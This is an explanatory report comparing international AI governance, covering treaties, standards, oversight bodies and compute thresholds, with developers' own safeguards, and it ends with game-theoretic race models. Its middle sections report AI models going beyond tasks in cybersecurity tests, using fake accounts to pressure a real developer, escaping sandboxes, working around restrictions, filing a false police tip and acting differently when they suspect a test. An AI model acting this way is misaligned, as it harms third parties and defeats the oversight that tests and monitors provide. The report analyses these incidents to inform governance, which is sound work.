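# International governance of advanced AI: treaties, technical standards and oversight bodies compared with developers' own safeguards

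## International AI rules and developers' own safeguards: the basics

International governance of advanced AI means the rules, standards, procedures and institutions through which states could jointly limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. These systems are usually called frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those about to surpass them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating other software. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models and make most decisions about safety. The word "developer" covers these companies and any state project that trains such models.

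Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether international rules should supplement or replace the companies' own safeguards. The disagreement is partly political and partly technical, because the way developers build a model determines what an outsider can see and stop.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection, and a leading model has hundreds of billions of them or more. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than an engineer writing them by hand. The program processes examples, the algorithm measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

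*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model to give it a broad base of knowledge, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses and reward the kinds of output they want. Next, they combine it with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let it browse the web. They then deploy the system, either to customers or only inside the company, and afterwards monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, staff and computing resources.

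Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps that go into training a model. Four figures are enough for a rough estimate:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of training

In December 2026, the online research publication Our World in Data estimated that GPT-6 Astra, from the US company OpenAI, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the highest estimate for any notable model. The H100, a chip made by the US company Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 300,000 H100s would reach GPT-6 Astra's total in about three months.

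The figure for a model's training compute depends on counting conventions. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* adds later fine-tuning to pre-training, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers. A law that sets a limit in FLOP has to specify these conventions, because otherwise two honest engineers could report totals that differ by a factor of two. It also has to require developers to report, since about half of the notable models in the database have no figure for training compute, and many of these are among the newest leading models.

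The chips sit in data centers, which have grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated in late November 2026, estimates that the Colossus 2 site, where the company SpaceXAI owns the chips, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. If all of that capacity went to a single training run, again at 40% use, it would match GPT-6 Astra's total in under three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier record holder with about half the capacity needed about 1.1 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and $35 billion of capital.

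### Where a rule could take hold

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, computing power, and the algorithms that turn them into a working system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is the easiest to govern. Large clusters of chips use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and regulators can count how many a buyer has. A handful of firms also dominate several steps of chip production. By contrast, data, algorithms and finished models are files or ideas that people can copy at almost no cost.

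It also helps that AI hardware is concentrated in two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These two governments could therefore bring most of the hardware under a common rule, but if either refused, the rule would have a large gap.

A government can intervene at several points between the chip factory and the user. It can control the sale of chips or require data centers to report their largest customers. It can require permission for any training run above a compute threshold, the amount of training compute at which a rule begins to apply. Later, it can require tests before release or place duties on the businesses that deploy the model. Once an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is released, the developer cannot recall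 the copies.

Each of these points has gaps. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, and some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little of it. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more computing time when it answers, which a limit on pre-training would not cover. They also describe distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with only 1,000 examples. A rule that applies on the day of release does not cover models while companies use them internally, where outsiders know little about them.

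### Alignment and developer safeguards

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers do it mainly through training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This shapes the model's behavior but gives no one a way to write a goal directly into its weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can therefore say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training.

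Developer safeguards include a company's own governance as well as alignment. This governance covers internal tests, release decisions, board oversight and the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most of this risk management was voluntary.

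Discussions of these safeguards often conflate whether a model behaves as its developer intends with whether the developer should be building or releasing it at all. Even if a model does exactly what the developer wants and every test confirms it, other governments may object because they distrust the developer's aims, or because a thief could copy the weights and retrain the model for another purpose. Conversely, a model that sometimes ignores instructions may be tolerable if it is weak and has no access to anything important.

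Testing can help show how a model will behave, but it has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before deployment. Even a perfect test would not settle whether the developer should proceed. That depends on how much risk is acceptable and who has the right to accept it for people in other countries who had no say.

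### Treaties, declarations, standards and oversight bodies

Governments have four main instruments for acting on that second kind of question together.

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries.

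A political declaration is a joint statement by governments or companies that creates no legal duty. For example, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War endorsed principles on borders and human rights in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which is not a treaty.

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to do, measure or document something. Standard dimensions for shipping containers let a crane in one country lift a container loaded in another.

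An AI oversight body is an institution with a mandate to assess, inspect or certify AI development across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency does comparable work for nuclear material. Its inspectors check that states have not diverted the material to weapons.

A single international regime can combine treaties, technical standards and oversight bodies. A treaty may require companies to follow a technical standard and may also create an oversight body to check that they do. Without a treaty, a standard binds only companies that choose to adopt it or whose domestic law requires it, and inspectors can enter only with permission.

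### Four jobs of governance

A system of governance, whatever its legal form, has to make rules, find out what developers are doing, decide how the rules apply to a particular model or project, and enforce those decisions. A rule against training a certain kind of model has little force if no one can find out about the training run, or if no one has the authority to act on that information.

| Job | Developer safeguards | National law | International regime |
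|---|---|---|---|
| Make the rule | The company writes its safety framework | A legislature or regulator | States negotiate; standards organisations supply technical detail |
| Obtain information | Company staff run tests; outside testers see what the company shows them | A regulator uses its legal powers to demand reports or inspect | States report; an oversight body or other states check |
| Decide | Executives, sometimes with the board | A regulator or court | Member states, or a body to which they give the power |
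| Enforce | Management, over its own staff and products | Regulators and courts, through fines or bans | Mostly states, through their own law and pressure on other states |

Under developer safeguards, the developer does all four jobs itself and also bears the cost of delaying a release. It knows the model best and can act within hours. National law gives some of the jobs to people who do not profit from the release, but their powers largely stop at the border. An international regime reaches further but usually relies on its members to carry out its decisions.

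Sastry and colleagues offer a similar list for the narrower case of computing power. They argue that control over chips can improve visibility into who is developing what, the allocation of resources among projects, and enforcement. It is less useful for deciding what the rules should be, since knowing where the chips are does not settle what their owners should be allowed to do with them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The assessment covers arrangements on paper and does not show how well they would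 work in an emergency.

### Two senses of "alternative"

People who call international governance an alternative to alignment may mean either of two quite different things.

Some people use "international governance" to mean a regime that stops AI development. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, propose an agreement to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training, restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and monitor AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using current, safe applications. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, potentially for decades. The proposal still requires solving alignment, but it removes the need to trust that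 developers will do so in time.

Scher and colleagues support the agreement because they think developers are not on course to align a superintelligence before they build one, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They concede that it has major drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI and the surrender of the American lead, and they say the political will for it does not yet exist. Someone can reject the plan without dismissing the risk if they are more optimistic about alignment than Scher and colleagues, or think a halt would give too much power to the states that enforce it.

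Others mean a regime that supervises developers while they go on building. Under government licensing, for example, a developer would have to meet set conditions before training or releasing a model, and officials could refuse permission. Developers would still need to do alignment work, but regulators would check it and there would be consequences for failure. Scher and colleagues object that regulators and standards bodies do not know how to align advanced AI either. This is a serious problem if a regulator must certify that a superintelligence is safe, but less of one if it can simply refuse a licence when the evidence is poor.

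A strict enough licensing system could amount to a halt. In practice, a halt and supervision differ when nobody can show whether a model is safe. A halt still forbids the project, while under supervision the answer depends on who has to prove what. The two also require different information. Inspectors enforcing a halt must find forbidden training runs and research. Supervisors must also judge the models that developers are allowed to build, so they need tests they can trust and access to the models.

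### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom produced the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The Seoul summit and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the Paris summit took place in February 2025. In August 2025, the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply, and the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on an AI scientific panel and a global dialogue. South Korea's AI Basic Act entered into force in January 2026. The second International AI Safety Report was published in February 2026, the same month as the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In July 2026, the UN panel released its preliminary report, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva, and the agreement on a World AI Cooperation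 Organization was signed in Shanghai. The World Internet Conference published its assessment in November 2026.

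## How far developers' own safeguards can be relied on

How well a developer can govern itself depends on how good its tests are and on whether anyone can make it act on a bad result. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, publishes its safety framework and long reports on its models, so outsiders can follow much of what it does. Its release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 is a recent example.

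### From training to release

Anthropic first trains a model toward the behavior described in a public document it calls a constitution. Staff then test what the model can do and compare the results with the company's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The framework, in effect since July, sets four capability thresholds. For each one, it lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and stricter ones that the company recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

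Anthropic publishes the test results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new model's card with the framework.

| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Anthropic's position on Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Protections in place since May 2025 for relevant models |
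| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Not reached |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Have enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible | Risk is low |
| Automated research | Replace all the company's researchers, or roughly double the pace of AI progress | Not reached |

These positions depend as much on judgment as on measurement. In one exercise on biological risk, participants used the model for a difficult task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.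 Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached the second threshold, but wants to know what score would have counted as reaching it and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability.

The fourth threshold is more contentious. Anthropic counts it as reached if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and further acceleration looks likely. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, multiplying them by 9 × 9 = 81.

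Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. He cites an estimate by the research nonprofit METR, published days before the release, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The dispute may partly be about definitions, since faster research does not necessarily double overall progress. In July, Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not reached if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors slow it down by as much. This clarification is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it favoured Anthropic and came as the company's models were approaching the threshold.

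Outside testers also examined the model before release. METR (2026) tested it through Anthropic's API, with some information from the company, and found that it did substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Under the framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, approve a company-wide risk report every three to six months and make the final decision on whether development and release plans can go ahead. The board hears of their decision afterwards. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

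Anthropic released the model in two versions on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Monitoring continues after release and also covers the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, automated checks of what models have done, and filters that block some actions as they happen.

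### What a developer can do that outsiders cannot

The strongest argument for relying on developers is that they can change the model. An inspector who finds a dangerous tendency can ask for a fix, but only the developer has the weights, training data and staff to make one. Developers can also search their own records on a scale that no outside inspector could match. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then checked the 9.2 million flagged transcripts for signs of further incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no other cases as serious. Relying on Claude to review Claude is an obvious weakness, but people could not have read that many transcripts.

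Some safeguards have improved. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

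Anthropic has also met one of its own public goals early, though it judged the result itself. It had promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

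Companies can also act quickly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait may become longer over time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation but lists the company's own steps as voluntary, so Anthropic could resume releases as quickly as it paused them.

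Handing testing to a public body does not remove the need for good security, because outside evaluators make mistakes too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, and some of them acted against real people. UK AISI then paused its riskiest evaluations, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

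### What tests can show

In the UK AISI incident, testers asked Claude Mythos 5, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

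Newer models have done much better in tests. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a program. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security, November 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that this evidence comes from controlled testing.

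The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that training has improved or that newer models are better at recognising a test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the newer models' better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Anthropic's investigators looked for a link to behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity and scoring each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with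 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the system card for giving little idea of how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or by how much. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it appears to be in a test, and if Claude did so, recognising tests would do no harm.

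A simple calculation shows why the missing information matters:

overall rate of bad behavior = (share of cases with suspicion × rate when suspicious) + (share without suspicion × rate when not suspicious)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3% of all scenarios. If suspicion doesn't change its behavior, the rate in real use should also be about 3%. But if it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, all the bad cases come from the remaining 10% of scenarios, and the rate there is 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 30%. Because both models would produce the same overall test result, a tester has to measure behavior with and without suspicion to tell them apart, for example by making scenarios more realistic or by suppressing the internal signs of awareness.

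Bad evaluation results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often treated its targets as simulated people, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

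Developers increasingly rely on monitoring to catch what tests miss. Typically, a second AI system reads an agent's actions and reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Incidents that developers found late

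A developer's access to its own records helps only if its staff search the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

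That scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering files to share with METR, and identified a fourth incident, which dated from January. Preparing for an outside review exposed the gap before the reviewers had read the files. The much larger scan of 481 million transcripts came later.

Anthropic blamed the summer's incidents on a failure of operational security and on two alignment problems. The models used motivated reasoning, finding excuses for what they were already doing, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) acknowledges that system cards had described both problems before the incidents. Even so, the company's containment did not stop the models from acting on these tendencies.

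In October, another Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

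These reports describe one company that looked for problems and published what it found. A developer that discloses nothing may have had fewer incidents or may have searched less, so counting published incidents is a poor way to compare companies. A regime that penalised every disclosure would discourage developers from looking for problems.

### What became of earlier promises

Leading US developers made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they chose in those frameworks.

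The industry's record on its own safeguards is mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which leading companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers, rushed products to market or published safety frameworks that lacked commitments. These cases show that each kind of failure has happened, but not how often. However, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own first version in 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require them.

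Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans for the company, recommendations for the industry and regular risk reports.

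Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. The second reason was that government action had been slow and politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

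The third reason is persuasive for that level of security, which a company probably cannot reach without government help, but less persuasive for giving up a pause, which needs no new technology. Anthropic defends giving up the pause by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported a similar explanation from an executive, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

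People also disagree about whether the old promise was ever firm. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic insider argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The insider accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that Anthropic employees had, on more than a dozen occasions, described the policy as binding. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company can sincerely intend to keep a promise that it has the power to withdraw.

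The current policy still makes some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and it cannot yet match them. Both promises depend on facts about rivals, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions are met. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause, which is how the November pause on releases could happen without a commitment requiring it.

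Critics have not accepted this as enough. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It also relayed an accusation from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, that the company was racing toward AI that can build itself. The same week, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that the signers included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. The statement is evidence of distrust among informed people, but it does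 not measure how safe Anthropic is compared with its competitors.

Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a new voluntary declaration in Paris on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list Google or Meta among the signatories. Developers committed to disclose known risks and to set up mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also committed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration does not specify who decides when an evaluation meets that condition, so a company could refuse an evaluator and still claim to have kept its commitment.

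### Who controls the board

A board of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, but directors answer to whoever elects them. If shareholders elect them, the directors have reason to protect the company's profits, which delaying a release may reduce.

Anthropic tries to weaken that link through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the voting structure in the company's filing to go public that month. A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. The seven co-founders hold it through a joint company, and their control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in that company. Public shareholders have almost no control. The trust's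 power has no end date, but it can be amended.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models create similar risks anyway. For ordinary decisions, they need only be informed. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

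This structure protects the board from investors who want a faster release. It is a weaker safeguard if the founders and trustees share the chief executive's view of the risks, or if they receive poor information. Using the power to elect directors also takes time, while a release can happen within days. Someone assessing such a trust should find out whether it can stop a release directly, and whether it has its own staff who can understand the evidence.

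### A checklist for judging a developer

Three questions help to judge how much weight a developer's assurances can bear.

1. **Who can overrule the chief executive before a release?** A right to hear about the decision afterwards is not enough. The body should have the power to delay a release and should see the test results in time to use it. Governments may also have this power. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that earlier Fable and Mythos models had been pulled because of government directives.

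2. **Who outside the company sees the evidence, and on what terms?** METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For a separate study, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. The current policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information important to judging the risk. A stronger arrangement would let reviewers choose which records to examine and publish criticism without the company's permission.

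3. **What happens if the company changes its policy?** At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each version with a record of what is different. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current in early December 2026, the fifth version to take effect that year. The policy requires no advance notice to the public, so a weaker rule can take effect on the day outsiders first read it.

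## Deciding whether the problem needs international rules

A developer that slows down for safety loses customers and investors to faster rivals, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. A country that restrains its developers faces the same imbalance with other countries. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

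Calls to slow AI development have come from inside the industry. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models and that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry could stop the work itself. That would require all the companies to stop together.

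A national law can solve this problem among companies in one country, because it binds them all at once. The case for international rules depends on whether the same problem exists between countries.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

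score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and e measures how much the team cares who built it. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have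 won anyway, trimming adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Teams take fewer precautions as enmity or the number of teams rises. They take more as µ rises, because a high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

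| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing more about rivals generally makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (e). With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close has less reason to take such a gamble. However, when enmity and µ are both low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

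This gives anyone designing a regime a reason to be careful about which information states exchange. Sharing how close each country is to a breakthrough could make the race worse. Reports on whether each country is keeping its promises serve a different purpose, and the race model does not cover them because it includes no promises. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

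The result also depends on who suffers in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster harms all teams equally. In another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that skips precautions, which gives outsiders less reason to intervene. That assumption is more realistic for a failed product that ruins its maker than for an engineered pandemic, which would also harm people outside the company.

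### A worked example with two states

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. An example with two states and illustrative numbers shows what changes without that assumption.

Each state chooses to develop AI carefully or fast. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and if both are fast it is 25%. In both situations the states are equally likely to win. If only one is fast, the chance of catastrophe is 22%, and the fast state wins 90% of the time when no catastrophe occurs. A state's expected payoff is:

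(chance of no catastrophe × chance of winning × 100) − (chance of catastrophe × its cost)

Suppose first that each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. A fast state facing a careful one then has an expected payoff of 0.78 × 0.90 × 100 − 0.22 × 100 = 48.2. Each cell below lists State A's payoff first, then State B's.

| Illustrative payoffs, catastrophe costs 100 | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
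| **A is careful** | 42.5, 42.5 | −14.2, 48.2 |
| **A is fast** | 48.2, −14.2 | 12.5, 12.5 |

Each state gets a higher payoff by racing, whether the other is careful (48.2 rather than 42.5) or races too (12.5 rather than −14.2). Both therefore race and get 12.5 each, although both would prefer the 42.5 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful will not hold here unless something changes the payoffs.

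If a catastrophe costs each state 200, the table looks different.

| Illustrative payoffs, catastrophe costs 200 | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 37.5, 37.5 | −36.2, 26.2 |
| **A is fast** | 26.2, −36.2 | −12.5, −12.5 |

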